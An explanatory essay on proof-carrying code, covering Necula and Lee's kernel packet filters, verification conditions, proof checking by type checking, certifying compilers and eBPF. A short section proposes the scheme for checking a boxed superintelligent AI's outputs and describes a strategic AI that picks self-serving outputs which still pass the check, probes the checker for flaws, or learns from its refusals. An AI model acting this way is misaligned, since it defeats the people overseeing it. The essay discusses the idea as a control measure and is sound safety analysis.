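# Proof-carrying code as a model for trusting the outputs of untrusted AI

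## Running code from a source you do not trust

Proof-carrying code is a technique for running software from a supplier whom the recipient has no reason to trust. The supplier attaches a mathematical proof that the program follows rules the recipient has published. The recipient's machine checks the proof and runs the program only if the check succeeds. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced the technique to let application programs install small pieces of machine code inside an operating system. Writers on AI safety have since proposed the same arrangement for an AI system more intelligent than any human. People would use the system's output only if it came with a proof that a simple machine could check.

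### The kernel's problem

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the memory, the disks and the network card. The hardware confines an ordinary program to its own address space, a private range of memory, so a faulty program can usually ruin only its own data. Code inside the kernel is not confined this way, so one stray write can corrupt another user's files or crash the whole machine.

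People wanted to run untrusted code in the kernel anyway, because it is fast there. A network monitor, for example, watches traffic to find faults and typically needs only a small fraction of the packets that arrive. If the kernel copies every packet to the monitor, most of that copying is wasted. The usual remedy is a packet filter, a small function that the monitor gives the kernel to run on each arriving packet and decide whether to keep it. In *The BSD Packet Filter*, McCanne and Jacobson (1993) measured how much time filtering before copying saves. With a filter that rejected everything, their design took about 5 microseconds per packet, regardless of size. The existing facility in Sun's operating system, which copied each packet before filtering it, took about 450 microseconds for a large one.

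The same pressure existed outside kernels. Customers of the desktop-publishing program Quark XPress could buy add-on modules from other companies, and users blamed Quark when bugs in those modules corrupted its data. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) uses this case to show the drawback of giving each module its own address space. Doing so would have contained the damage, but every call across the boundary would have had to enter the kernel, copy its arguments, save the processor's registers and switch address spaces, then repeat the process on return. Even highly optimised calls of this kind often took a hundred to a thousand times as long as an ordinary procedure call.

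### Signatures, interpreters, inserted checks and safe languages

One approach was to identify who wrote the code. A digital signature is cryptographic data that ties a file to the holder of a certificate and shows whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. In August 1996, Microsoft (1996) announced Authenticode, which brought signatures to software downloaded from the web. An individual could buy a signing certificate for $20. That month, the programmer Fred McLain put a valid signature on Exploder, a small program that a web page could load into Internet Explorer to shut down Windows 95 and switch off the computer. *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (Microsoft, 1996) conceded that Authenticode does not check software for bugs or malicious intent, but defended it as a way of holding publishers to account. The certificate company VeriSign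 revoked McLain's certificate some weeks later. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, this had little effect at first because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revocations.

Accountability helps when the publisher has a reputation and can be located. But it works only after the damage, and O'Reilly adds that a signed program, once running, might erase the trail that leads back to its author. The name on the certificate can also be wrong. CERT (2001), a computer-security response centre, warned of fake certificates that VeriSign had issued in the name of Microsoft Corporation. A more serious problem is that a signature shows only where a program came from, and Necula and Lee point out that one can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

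An interpreter removes the need to trust the author, because the processor never runs the foreign code directly. In the BSD Packet Filter, for example, the application writes its filter in a small artificial instruction set. A program inside the kernel reads the instructions one at a time, carries out each one itself, and checks every memory reference. If a filter tries to read outside the packet, the interpreter stops it and rejects the packet. This approach is robust but slow. Necula and Lee found such filters about ten times slower than the machine code they could run without checks.

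Wahbe and colleagues modified the machine code itself, a method they called software fault isolation. Every address a module may write to begins with the same few bits, as all the telephone numbers in a town begin with the same area code. Before each write or jump that a tool cannot verify in advance, the tool inserts two instructions. The first clears the leading bits of the target address, and the second fills in the module's own. A stray write still happens, but it lands in the module's own memory. The added instructions increased running time by about 4% on average in their test programs. Necula and Lee note that the overhead can reach 20% when the checks must also cover reads and the module communicates often with its surroundings.

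Their more serious objection was that the method can enforce only rules about regions of memory. A kernel might need a subtler rule, such as letting foreign code change a table entry only when a tag beside the entry permits it. Even so, software fault isolation has lasted well. Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues list Native Client and WebAssembly, two systems for running compiled code in web browsers, among its descendants.

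The remaining approach was to restrict the language. In a type-safe language, the compiler rejects programs that, for example, treat an arbitrary number as a memory address. An experimental operating system called SPIN let applications extend its kernel if the extensions were written in the safe part of the language Modula-3 and compiled by a trusted compiler. This requires everyone to write in one language, and the kernel's safety depends on the whole compiler. Run-time checks also remain, even when they are unnecessary. Every packet on the network in question was at least 64 bytes long, which made many bounds checks pointless, but programmers could not express this in Modula-3's types, so the compiler left the checks in. Java brought a similar approach to the web. In the slides *Java Security*, Felten attributed most breaches of Java's security to breakdowns in type safety.

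### The producer proves, the consumer checks

Necula and Lee wanted to run machine code from any supplier and any source language at full speed, with a guarantee about what it does. They achieved this by requiring the supplier to show that the code is safe. They call the supplier the *code producer* and the recipient, who sets the rules and bears the consequences, the *code consumer*. In the AI case, the producer is the AI system.

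The consumer begins by publishing a *safety policy*, a formal statement of what an acceptable program may do. For packet filters, the policy had four rules. The filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory. It may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. It must not change certain processor registers that the kernel needs afterwards.

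The producer then writes a program and a *formal proof* that the program obeys the policy. A formal proof is written in an artificial language, and each line either is an axiom (a statement accepted at the outset) or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A typical rule allows the line "Q" once "P" and "if P then Q" have both appeared. Unlike a proof in a mathematics journal, a formal proof can't skip steps that a competent reader could fill in. Checking a line takes no insight because it only requires comparing patterns of symbols.

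A *proof checker* is a small program that makes this comparison. It takes a statement and a text and decides whether the text is a valid proof of the statement; it does not look for proofs itself. The consumer works out from the received code what the proof has to establish, so a valid proof about a different program will not pass. The consumer checks the proof once, which took one to three milliseconds for the filters of 1996, and can then run the program as often as it likes with no further checks.

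The consumer of proof-carrying code does not need to know who wrote it. In the follow-up paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula calls signatures weak because they depend on personal authority, and even trusted people make mistakes or turn malicious. Code with a proof attached can pass through any number of unreliable intermediaries. If someone alters it on the way, either the check fails and the consumer does not run it, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

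### Finding and checking

The scheme is worthwhile only because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Suppose a customer has twenty unpaid invoices with a firm and sends a single bank transfer without saying which ones it covers. To find a selection that adds up to exactly that amount, the firm's bookkeeper might have to try a great many of the 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible selections. If the customer tells her the transfer covers invoices 3, 7, 12 and 18, she only has to add four figures and compare the total with the transfer. She doesn't need to trust the customer, because she can check the sum herself.

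If the customer instead claims that *no* selection matches, the obvious proof is a list of a million failed sums, and checking it is no quicker than doing the search. A shorter proof may exist (for example, if every invoice is a whole number of pounds and the transfer is not), but this is not guaranteed. Checking is therefore quick only when the proof is short, and some true statements may have only very long proofs. Necula and Lee acknowledge that safety proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, although theirs did not. Necula also qualifies the general principle, saying only that checking proofs is "believed to be much easier" than generating them.

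The division of labour helps even where proofs are hard to find. The producer searches for a proof once, at its own pace, and may use computationally intensive tools, guesswork or human help. These methods don't have to be reliable, because the checker will reject any faulty proof they produce.

### Programs that no procedure can judge

The safety of programs is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. This is a well-known reason to think that the whole project must fail. A program might carry out a long calculation and overwrite the kernel's memory if the calculation ever ends. Such a program is safe exactly when the calculation runs forever, so a procedure that correctly sorted all programs could also determine whether any given calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

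*Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, a talk by Sun and Su about the Linux kernel, describes the difficulty as a conflict between soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never certifies a property that does not hold, and a complete one always certifies a property that does. Turing's result rules out a verifier that is sound and complete and also reaches an answer on every program.

The code consumer avoids the undecidable problem of determining whether an arbitrary program is safe by giving up completeness. It refuses any program that arrives without a valid proof of safety, even if the program is safe. The consumer only has to check whether the proof is valid, and a checker can always do that by reading the proof to the end. The undecidable problem passes to the producer, which, unlike a general-purpose judge of programs, can choose to write programs whose safety it knows how to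 prove.

The drawback is that the consumer rejects some safe programs, either because the producer has failed to find a proof or because the consumer's axioms are too weak for any proof to exist. A rejection is therefore not in itself evidence that a program is dangerous. Necula and Lee suggest that the producer can avoid some of these rejections by adding a run-time check just before the step in doubt. If the program tests that an address is within bounds before using it, the proof at that point becomes easy, though the program runs a little slower.

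Linux accepts kernel extensions in a format called eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, and the kernel analyses each one itself without requiring a proof. Because the analysis relies on approximations, it rejects some safe extensions, which Jia, Qin and colleagues describe in *Rex* as one of the system's significant usability problems. In *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Sun (2025) proposed to Linux developers that a program outside the kernel do the heavy reasoning in such cases and return a proof for the kernel to check, so that the kernel could accept safe extensions it would otherwise reject.

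### A producer with plans of its own

The guarantee holds whatever the producer's motives, which is why it appeals to people who worry about advanced AI. They use *oracle* to mean an AI system meant only to answer questions, and *boxing* to mean isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, controlled channel. Applying proof-carrying code to a boxed AI would mean putting a checker on that channel to block any output that lacks a valid proof.

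A proof guarantees only what the policy covers. A packet filter can obey all four of the kernel's rules and still throw away every packet its user wanted to see. If a careless programmer wrote the filter, this is a bug that somebody will notice and fix. A *strategic producer* is one that knows how its output will be checked and used, and chooses the output to further its own aims. When two different selections of invoices match the transfer, the bookkeeper's customer can name whichever suits him, and her addition will come out right. A strategic producer can likewise choose whichever output suits it among those that pass the check. It might also study the checker for mistakes, or learn something from what the checker refuses.

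The suppliers of code to Necula and Lee's kernel had roughly human ability and mostly wanted to get a filter running. The question for AI is how much of the guarantee still holds when the supplier is a hostile superintelligence, more capable than the people who wrote the policy and built the checker.

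## How a proof-carrying program is built and checked

How much a proof restricts a hostile producer depends on what the proof must establish. In Necula and Lee's scheme, it must establish a single formula, the program's *verification condition*, which anyone can compute from the program and the safety policy. If this formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.

The code producer computes the condition for its program, proves it, and sends the program and the proof in one file. The code consumer computes the condition again from the code it received, so it does not have to trust the producer about what the proof establishes. It checks the attached proof against this condition and only then loads the code, which runs without further checks. In a later textbook chapter, Necula writes that the consumer must make sure the proof follows the agreed rules, concerns the policy the consumer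 wants to enforce, and matches the code.

Necula and Lee work through one small example in full. They admit it is somewhat contrived, but it is short enough to follow by hand and uses every part of the scheme.

### A table entry and its tag

An operating-system kernel keeps a table of information about its users' processes (running programs). Each entry is two neighbouring 8-byte words of memory, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry. It may never change the tag, and it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not access the rest of the table.

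The kernel lets each process install machine code for working with its entry. Before calling this code, the kernel puts the entry's address in r0, one of the processor's *registers*, or built-in 64-bit storage slots.

The following program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it.

| No. | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | put r0 + 8, the address of the data word, in r1 |
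| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | load the data word into r0 |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | load the tag into r2 |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add 1 to the copy of the data word in r0 |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | if r2 is 0, skip to L1 |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | store r0 at the address in r1 |
| 7 | L1: RET | return to the kernel |

Necula and Lee made the program awkward on purpose, to show that the tricks programmers use for speed do not hinder a proof. Instruction 2 overwrites r0, which held the address of the tag, so instruction 3 has to load the tag from 8 bytes before the data word. The program also loads and increments the data word before checking whether it may write the result back, because this ordering suits the processor's pipeline.

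### What the kernel publishes

The safety policy has three components. One is the *verification-condition generator*, the procedure that turns a program into a formula. Another is a set of axioms and inference rules for proving such formulas, most of them ordinary logic and some of them about computer arithmetic. The last is the *precondition*, which describes the situation in which the kernel will call the code. For the table, the precondition is:

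Pre = (r0 mod 2<sup>64</sup> = r0) ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". The expression rd(a) means that it is safe to read the word at address a, and wr(a) means that it is also safe to write there. The sign ⊕ is the processor's 64-bit addition, in which a sum that goes past the largest number continues from zero. The symbol rm stands for the entire contents of memory, treated as one more register, and sel(rm, a) is the word at address a. The clause with "mod" means only that r0 holds a number that fits in a register.

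In words, the code may read the tag and the data word 8 bytes after it, and it may write the data word if the tag is not zero. No clause contains wr(r0), so the tag is read-only. No clause mentions any other address, so a program that accesses one has nothing to base a proof on. The code must also not change certain registers that the kernel relies on. That rule needs no clause, because the example's instruction set can refer only to r0 through r10, which the code is free to change.

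The kernel must also ensure that the precondition, Pre, is true whenever it calls the code, so the producer may assume Pre in its proof.

A policy can also include a *postcondition*, a formula that must hold when the code returns. In the example it is "true", so it imposes no requirement. Necula and Lee sketch a stricter version in which the tag is a lock. The code would have to acquire the lock before writing the data word, and a postcondition would require it to release the lock before returning. Policies for whole programming languages are longer. The one for Java's type system in Necula's chapter has about 150 proof rules.

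### A processor that can get stuck

The policy also needs an exact account of what running a program means. Necula and Lee give one by describing an *abstract machine*, a simplified mathematical version of the DEC Alpha processor they used. Its state is a pair (ρ, pc), where ρ is the contents of all the registers and of memory, and pc, the program counter, is the number of the current instruction. Each kind of instruction has a rule that gives the next state. For example, ADDQ r0, 1, r0 increases both r0 and pc by 1.

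Unlike the real chip, the abstract machine tests every memory access. At LDQ r2, −8(r1), it moves to the next state only if rd(r1 ⊖ 8) is true, where ⊖ is 64-bit subtraction. If the test fails, no rule applies, so the machine has no next state and is stuck. It does not report an error or jump to a recovery routine.

A program counts as safe exactly when it never gets stuck on the abstract machine. The real Alpha performs none of these tests, but if someone has proved in advance that every test would succeed, it will behave as the abstract machine does. The scheme can therefore omit run-time checks without losing the protection they provide.

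The abstract machine leaves out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts. Necula and Lee considered a complete description of the chip too complex to trust, and unnecessary for memory safety.

### Working backwards through the program

The generator works backwards from the last instruction. It writes, for each instruction, the condition that must be true just before that instruction runs for the rest of the run to be safe.

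The condition before RET is the postcondition. For an addition, the generator takes the condition for the next instruction and replaces the destination register with the sum. For instance, if r1 must be a writable address after the program puts r0 ⊕ 8 in r1, then r0 ⊕ 8 must be a writable address beforehand. For a load, the generator replaces the destination register with the loaded word and adds the requirement that the address be readable. For a store, it replaces rm with upd(rm, a, v), the memory after writing the value v at address a, and adds the requirement that a be writable. For a branch, the generator writes two implications, one for when the program jumps and one for when it continues to the next instruction.

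The table shows the result for the seven instructions, in the order the generator produces it. It omits the branch's clause, "if r2 = 0, then true", which is trivially true.

| Just before | Condition |
|---|---|
| 7 (RET) | true |
| 6 (store r0 at r1) | wr(r1) |
| 5 (skip if r2 is 0) | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 4 (add 1 to r0) | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 3 (load the tag) | rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
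| 2 (load the data word) | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 1 (put r0 ⊕ 8 in r1) | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) |

Instruction 4 does not change the condition, because it changes only r0, which the condition at that point does not contain. The expression upd has disappeared because nothing in the program reads memory after the store. If something did, the proof would need two more rules, which Necula includes among the basic ones: reading the address just written gives the value written, and reading any other address gives the value that was there before.

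The condition for instruction 1 is about a particular r0 and a particular memory. The kernel needs it to hold in every situation in which it might call the code, so the complete verification condition is:

∀r0 ∀rm. Pre ⇒ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))

The sign ∀ means "for all". Necula and Lee call the complete formula the *safety predicate* and write it SP(Π, Pre, Post), where Π is the program and Post is the postcondition.

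### Why the formula is provable

The proof assumes Pre and derives the rest from it. Much of the proof shows that r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 is the same address as r0. In 64-bit arithmetic the result lies between 0 and 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, so it can equal r0 only if r0 is in that range. The published rules therefore allow the two to be treated as equal only when the starting number fits in a register, and Pre includes the clause r0 mod 2<sup>64</sup> = r0 to guarantee that r0 does.

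Pre contains the requirement rd(r0 ⊕ 8), that the data word be readable, exactly as written. The requirement rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) simplifies to rd(r0), which Pre also contains. The remaining implication is that if sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) is not zero, then wr(r0 ⊕ 8) holds. The same simplification turns sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) into sel(rm, r0), the tag, and Pre states that wr(r0 ⊕ 8) holds if the tag is not zero. Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover found this proof automatically.

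Without instruction 5, the program would be unsafe because it would write the data word whatever the tag is. The generator would then have no branch at which to write an "if", so the condition would require wr(r0 ⊕ 8) unconditionally. Pre supports this only when the tag is not zero, so the condition would be false for an entry with a zero tag. If the published rules can prove only true formulas, no proof of the condition would exist, and the producer could not get the program accepted.

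### The safety theorem

One step is still missing. The kernel checks a proof of a formula, but what it wants is a program that behaves. A theorem connects the two. Necula and Lee state it for any program Π, precondition Pre and postcondition Post:

If ⊢ SP(Π, Pre, Post), then for every starting state ρ₀ that satisfies Pre, and every state (ρ, pc) that the abstract machine reaches from ρ₀ and the first instruction, either

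- Π<sub>pc</sub> = RET and ρ satisfies Post, or
- there is a state (ρ′, pc′) such that (ρ, pc) → (ρ′, pc′).

The sign ⊢ means "the published rules can prove", Π<sub>pc</sub> is the current instruction, and the arrow is one step of the abstract machine. In words, if the verification condition has a proof, then at every moment of every run the program has either finished properly or can continue. A forbidden memory access would leave the machine stuck, neither properly finished nor able to continue, so the program never makes one.

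The 1996 paper leaves the proof to a technical report, but in a 1997 follow-up, Necula proves the corresponding theorem for a closely related machine. The central step is what he calls the progress lemma. If the condition beside the current instruction is true in the current state, then either the instruction is RET and the postcondition holds, or the machine can take a step and the condition beside the instruction it reaches is true in the new state.

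Instruction 3, which loads the tag into r2, shows why. The condition beside it includes rd(r1 ⊖ 8). If the condition is true, the machine's test of that address succeeds and the machine can execute the load. The rest of the condition is the one beside instruction 4 with the loaded word substituted for r2. After the load, r2 holds that word, so the condition beside instruction 4 is true. Necula argues the same way for the other kinds of instruction. The producer's proof shows that the condition beside instruction 1 follows from Pre, so that condition is true at the start, and each step then makes the next instruction's condition true.

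The theorem applies only to runs that begin in a state satisfying Pre. If the kernel calls the table program with anything other than a valid entry's address in r0, the theorem guarantees nothing about that run. The theorem covers any program whose condition has a proof, regardless of who the producer is or how it found the proof.

### Checking a proof by checking its type

The kernel must now distinguish a proof from text that only resembles one, using a checker simple enough to trust. Necula and Lee reduced this task to *type checking*, which compilers use to catch errors such as multiplying a number by a name. In a typed language, each function has a declaration of what it accepts and returns, and the type checker confirms that every part of an expression matches these declarations.

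They wrote their formulas and proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, a small typed language for describing systems of logic. In LF, each formula P has a corresponding type, pf P, whose objects are the proofs of P. Each inference rule is a function. For example, the rule that derives P ∧ Q from P and Q takes objects of types pf P and pf Q and returns an object of type pf (P ∧ Q). A complete proof is a single expression built by nesting these functions. To check that it proves the verification condition, the consumer works out the expression's type and compares it with pf followed by the condition it computed from the code. A misapplied rule shows up as a function with the wrong type of argument.

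The proof for the table program assumes at one point that the tag is not zero. It would be a serious flaw if the proof could keep using that assumption indefinitely. In LF, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and the assumption is the function's argument. An argument has no meaning outside its function, so a proof that uses the assumption anywhere else fails the type check.

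Necula proves that the translation matches each valid derivation in the logic to one well-typed LF object in a standard form, and that each such object corresponds to a derivation. He also defines a fragment of LF that is enough for these proofs. In full LF, deciding whether two types are the same can take exponential time in the worst case, and the fragment replaces this comparison with a simpler procedure.

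The 1996 type checker was about five pages of C code, and Necula and Lee say that a programmer who distrusts it can easily write another. Their checker took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof for the table program. The whole file for that program was 340 bytes. The first 45 bytes were machine code, followed by a list of the proof rules used and then the proof.

Everything about tables, packets and the Alpha processor is in the policy's axioms and rules, not in the checker. The consumer gives the checker these axioms and rules as a list of declarations, and can enforce a different policy by changing the list without changing the checker. A false axiom in the list could let a bad program through even if the checker is correct.

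### Tampering

Suppose someone intercepts the file on its way to the kernel and deletes instruction 5, the branch that protects the data word, but leaves the proof unchanged. The kernel computes the verification condition from the six instructions that arrive. This condition now contains wr(r0 ⊕ 8) without an "if", so the attached proof does not prove it and the kernel rejects the program.

If the intruder leaves the branch in place but changes instruction 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the verification condition stays the same. The condition beside that instruction does not contain r0, so it does not depend on the size of the increment. The old proof is therefore still valid, and the kernel runs the altered program, which adds 2 to the data word. The owner may not want this result, but it does not violate the policy, which restricts where the program writes and not what it puts in the data word.

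Other alterations can also pass the check. Reordering instructions or using different registers often leaves the condition unchanged, and an intruder can also rewrite the program completely and attach a new proof. Necula and Lee point out that the guarantee holds in all these cases. The safety theorem covers every pair of program and proof that passes the check, including pairs an intruder has altered. The intruder in effect becomes the code producer, whom the consumer never trusted.

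The 1996 paper describes the files as "completely tamper-proof", which is a little too strong. Necula's follow-up states more exactly that an alteration is "either detected or harmless with respect to the safety policy". A digital signature would have exposed the change from 1 to 2, since it would no longer have matched the file, but proof-carrying code does not check whether a program still does what its author intended.

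### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters. The precondition tells the filter's author that r1 holds the packet's address, r2 its length, and r3 the address of 16 bytes of scratch memory. The permission to read the packet is:

∀i. (i ≥ 0 ∧ i < r2 ∧ (i & 7) = 0) ⇒ rd(r1 ⊕ i)

The condition (i & 7) = 0 requires i to be a multiple of 8, because the processor reads memory in aligned 8-byte words. The filter may therefore read any aligned word that begins inside the packet. A similar clause lets it write to the scratch memory, and another rules out overlap between the packet and the scratch memory. The precondition also includes the minimum packet length, r2 ≥ 64, which Modula-3's types could not express.

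The four filters were written by hand in the Alpha's assembly language. IP is the internet's basic packet format, TCP runs on top of it and carries most ordinary traffic, and ARP lets machines on a local network find each other.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
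| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Checking took roughly 98 microseconds per instruction for the shortest filter and 50 for the longest, so checking time grew more slowly than program length. Exponential growth is possible in principle and did not appear here, but the filters, at 8 to 47 instructions, were too short to test this well. The theorem prover, which its makers called "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no help.

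Writing the filters by hand allowed optimisations that the checker did not have to know about. For example, the TCP filter has to find the destination port, whose position depends on the length of the header before it. A straightforward version reads one byte of the packet, keeps its last four bits, multiplies by 4 and adds 16. The hand-written version loads eight bytes at once, shifts them 46 places to the right, keeps the relevant bits with a single mask and adds 16. The checker does not need to recognise this optimisation, because the formula includes the arithmetic and the producer has to prove whatever follows from it. The position can be as high as 76, and a packet may be only 64 bytes long, so a filter that read the port without first making sure that it lay inside the packet would produce an unprovable condition.

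The speed tests used a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and an Alpha with a 175-megahertz processor. The filters with proofs ran about ten times as fast as the interpreted filters of the BSD Packet Filter, and about 25% faster than the same filters with the checks inserted by software fault isolation. Necula reports that they were twice as fast as filters in Modula-3.

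Against this stands the cost of checking the proof, which the rival methods avoid. For the TCP filter, Necula and Lee calculated how many packets it takes before the time saved makes up for the 1.71 milliseconds of checking:

| Compared with | Packets needed | At about 1,000 packets a second |
|---|---|---|
| BSD Packet Filter | 1,200 | 1.2 seconds |
| Modula-3 | 10,500 | 10.5 seconds |
| software fault isolation | 28,000 | 28 seconds |

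A network monitor runs for hours, so even 28 seconds is negligible. For code that runs only once, checking would take more time than it saved, so safety would be the only reason to do it.

The comparison with software fault isolation is slightly uneven. To use that method, the authors assumed that the kernel places each packet at the start of a 2,048-byte block, and they let the filter read the entire block, including any bytes past the packet's end. Software fault isolation therefore enforced a looser rule than the other methods. All the timings also come from test programs processing recorded traffic, not from filters in a live kernel. A 25% lead measured under these conditions is modest evidence, but the tenfold lead over interpretation is large enough that it would remain even if the measurements were considerably off.

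The filters with inserted checks were then given proofs too, with the precondition adjusted so that the whole 2,048-byte block was readable. File sizes and checking times hardly changed. The proofs are useful because a consumer who receives code with inserted checks has to confirm that the checks are there. A simple validator can do this if there is a check at every risky instruction. But if a compiler has removed the checks it considered unnecessary, the validator must repeat the compiler's reasoning, and no such validator existed in 1996. With a proof attached, the producer does that reasoning and the same five-page checker verifies it.

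### Loops, and a list of pairs

The generator can work backwards through the packet filters because they contain no loops. In a loop, the last instruction leads back to the first, so the generator would never finish. The standard remedy is a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. The producer sends the invariant with the code, and the generator uses it to cut the program into pieces without loops. The proof must then show that the invariant is true when the program first reaches the loop. It must also show that if the invariant is true at the start of one pass, every memory access in that pass is allowed and the invariant is true again at the start of the next. The consumer does not need to trust the invariant, because a false one would make the proof impossible.

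Necula and Lee tried this on a routine that computes the checksum of an IP packet's header, a number the receiver uses to detect damage in transit. The routine had 39 instructions, 8 of them in the main loop, and ran twice as fast as the C version in the kernel they were using. The file was 1,610 bytes, and checking it took 3.6 milliseconds. Their prover could not find the invariant, so they had to write it themselves, and they considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

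The policies so far restrict which addresses a program may use. Necula's 1997 paper applies the scheme to a richer kind of policy. Its example is ML, a type-safe programming language. Every ML program relies on support code called the *run-time system*, which programmers sometimes extend with code written in C or assembly language. The ML compiler doesn't type-check these extensions, so a single faulty one can undermine the safety of the code around it.

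Necula's example is an assembly-language function that adds up a list in which each item is either a whole number or a pair of whole numbers. The policy consists of typing rules that describe how the ML compiler lays out its data. Under one rule, a program with the address of a non-empty list may read the word there, which holds an item, and the next word, which holds the rest of the list. The precondition is that the function receives a list of the right type, and the postcondition is that it returns a whole number. The loop invariant is that one register holds a list of that type (the part still to be added) and another holds a whole number (the total so far). The proof shows that the function reads memory only where the typing rules permit and that its result has the right type, but not that the result is the correct sum. Necula used the same type checker for this policy as for the packet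 filters and changed only the list of declarations.

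## Who writes the proofs: theorem provers, compilers and language models

The consumer's side of the scheme was largely finished in 1996, since a five-page checker could accept a valid proof from any source. Necula and Lee still considered generating the proofs the main practical difficulty. When their theorem prover got stuck on a packet filter, the programmer had to add a fact of arithmetic, for example that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. The system stored each fact and in time handled most practical filters without help, but it could not supply loop invariants.

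### Guessing a loop invariant

Suppose a routine adds up all the 8-byte words in a packet and must follow the same reading rule as the packet filters. Register r1 holds the packet's address, r2 holds its length, and i is a counter.

1. Set i to 0.
2. If i is at least r2, stop.
3. Read the word at r1 ⊕ i and add it to the total.
4. Add 8 to i and go back to step 2.

The policy allows the read in step 3 if i is at least 0, less than r2 and a multiple of 8. The test in step 2 guarantees that i is less than r2. The other two facts have to come from the loop invariant, which must hold every time the program reaches step 2. Here "i is at least 0 and a multiple of 8" works. It is true at the start, when i is 0. If it is true at the beginning of a pass, the read is allowed, and adding 8 makes it true again for the next pass. (The precondition keeps packet lengths below 2<sup>32</sup>, so i cannot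 run past the largest 64-bit number and wrap round.)

This takes only a few lines to check, but finding it requires a guess, and similar guesses fail. "i is at least 0" is true on every pass but too weak, because it does not show that i is a multiple of 8. "i is less than r2" is false the last time the program reaches step 2, when i is 64 for a 64-byte packet.

Branches can in principle make proofs grow exponentially. If the two paths from a branch meet again, the condition for the rest of the program appears in both of the generator's implications. Each further branch can double the number of copies, so thirty branches in a row can produce 2<sup>30</sup>, more than a billion. Necula and Lee expected this growth in programs with long runs of conditionals and no loops in between. They had not encountered it, perhaps because they wrote their programs by hand and people find such code hard to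 follow. Their remedy was to place invariants between branches even where there is no loop. The producer then proves each stretch of code once, so thirty branches need about thirty small proofs, although somebody has to supply the extra invariants.

### Compilers that emit proofs

Necula and Lee hoped to get many of these proofs from a *certifying compiler*, which emits machine code and a proof that the code is safe. They describe someone who compiles a program written in Standard ML, a type-safe language, throws away the source, and then has to convince a stranger that the machine code is safe. The compiler has already established why the program is safe by type-checking the source, so it only needs to carry those reasons through the translation. When it puts the address of a list in a register, it can record that the register holds a list. It can also write the loop invariants, because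 it has the type of every variable at the top of every loop. Where the types are not enough, as with array bounds, it can insert a run-time check and base the proof on that.

In 1996 they had only a toy compiler of this kind. Two years later they described Touchstone, a certifying compiler for a type-safe subset of C, and a compiler for Java followed. Programmers who used these compilers wrote ordinary source code and never had to look at a proof.

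This works only when the source already contains the reason why the property holds. Type safety qualifies because the language requires it of every program, but richer properties usually don't. In Necula's list-adding function, for example, the types don't specify that the result must be the correct total, so a compiler has nothing to translate. People wrote the proofs of such properties themselves. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, cite the best-known examples, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, each of which took many person-years.

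### What became of the scheme

Proof-carrying code in its original form never became a common way to distribute software, but a reduced version is widely used in Java. Java compilers attach to a method a table of the types that hold where jumps land, and the virtual machine checks the table instead of working out the types itself. The entries for loops are in effect loop invariants restricted to types. Only the part of proof-carrying code that a compiler can do without the programmer's help has spread widely.

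Linux instead left the analysis to the consumer. According to Necula and Lee, the BSD Packet Filter already took a few microseconds before running each filter to check that every instruction code was valid and that every jump went forwards and stayed inside the program. With eBPF, the kernel does much more in advance. It follows the possible paths through an extension and tracks what each register might contain.

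Program authors need only an ordinary compiler, and this convenience probably explains much of eBPF's success. One team of kernel developers does the difficult work once, whereas the 1996 scheme would have required every author to do some of it. But the consumer has to trust a large analyser instead of a small checker. If the analyser cannot prove that a safe program is safe, the author must rewrite the program until it can, whereas under the 1996 scheme the author could have sent a better proof. The 2025 proposal to let Linux accept proofs for the difficult cases would give authors that option.

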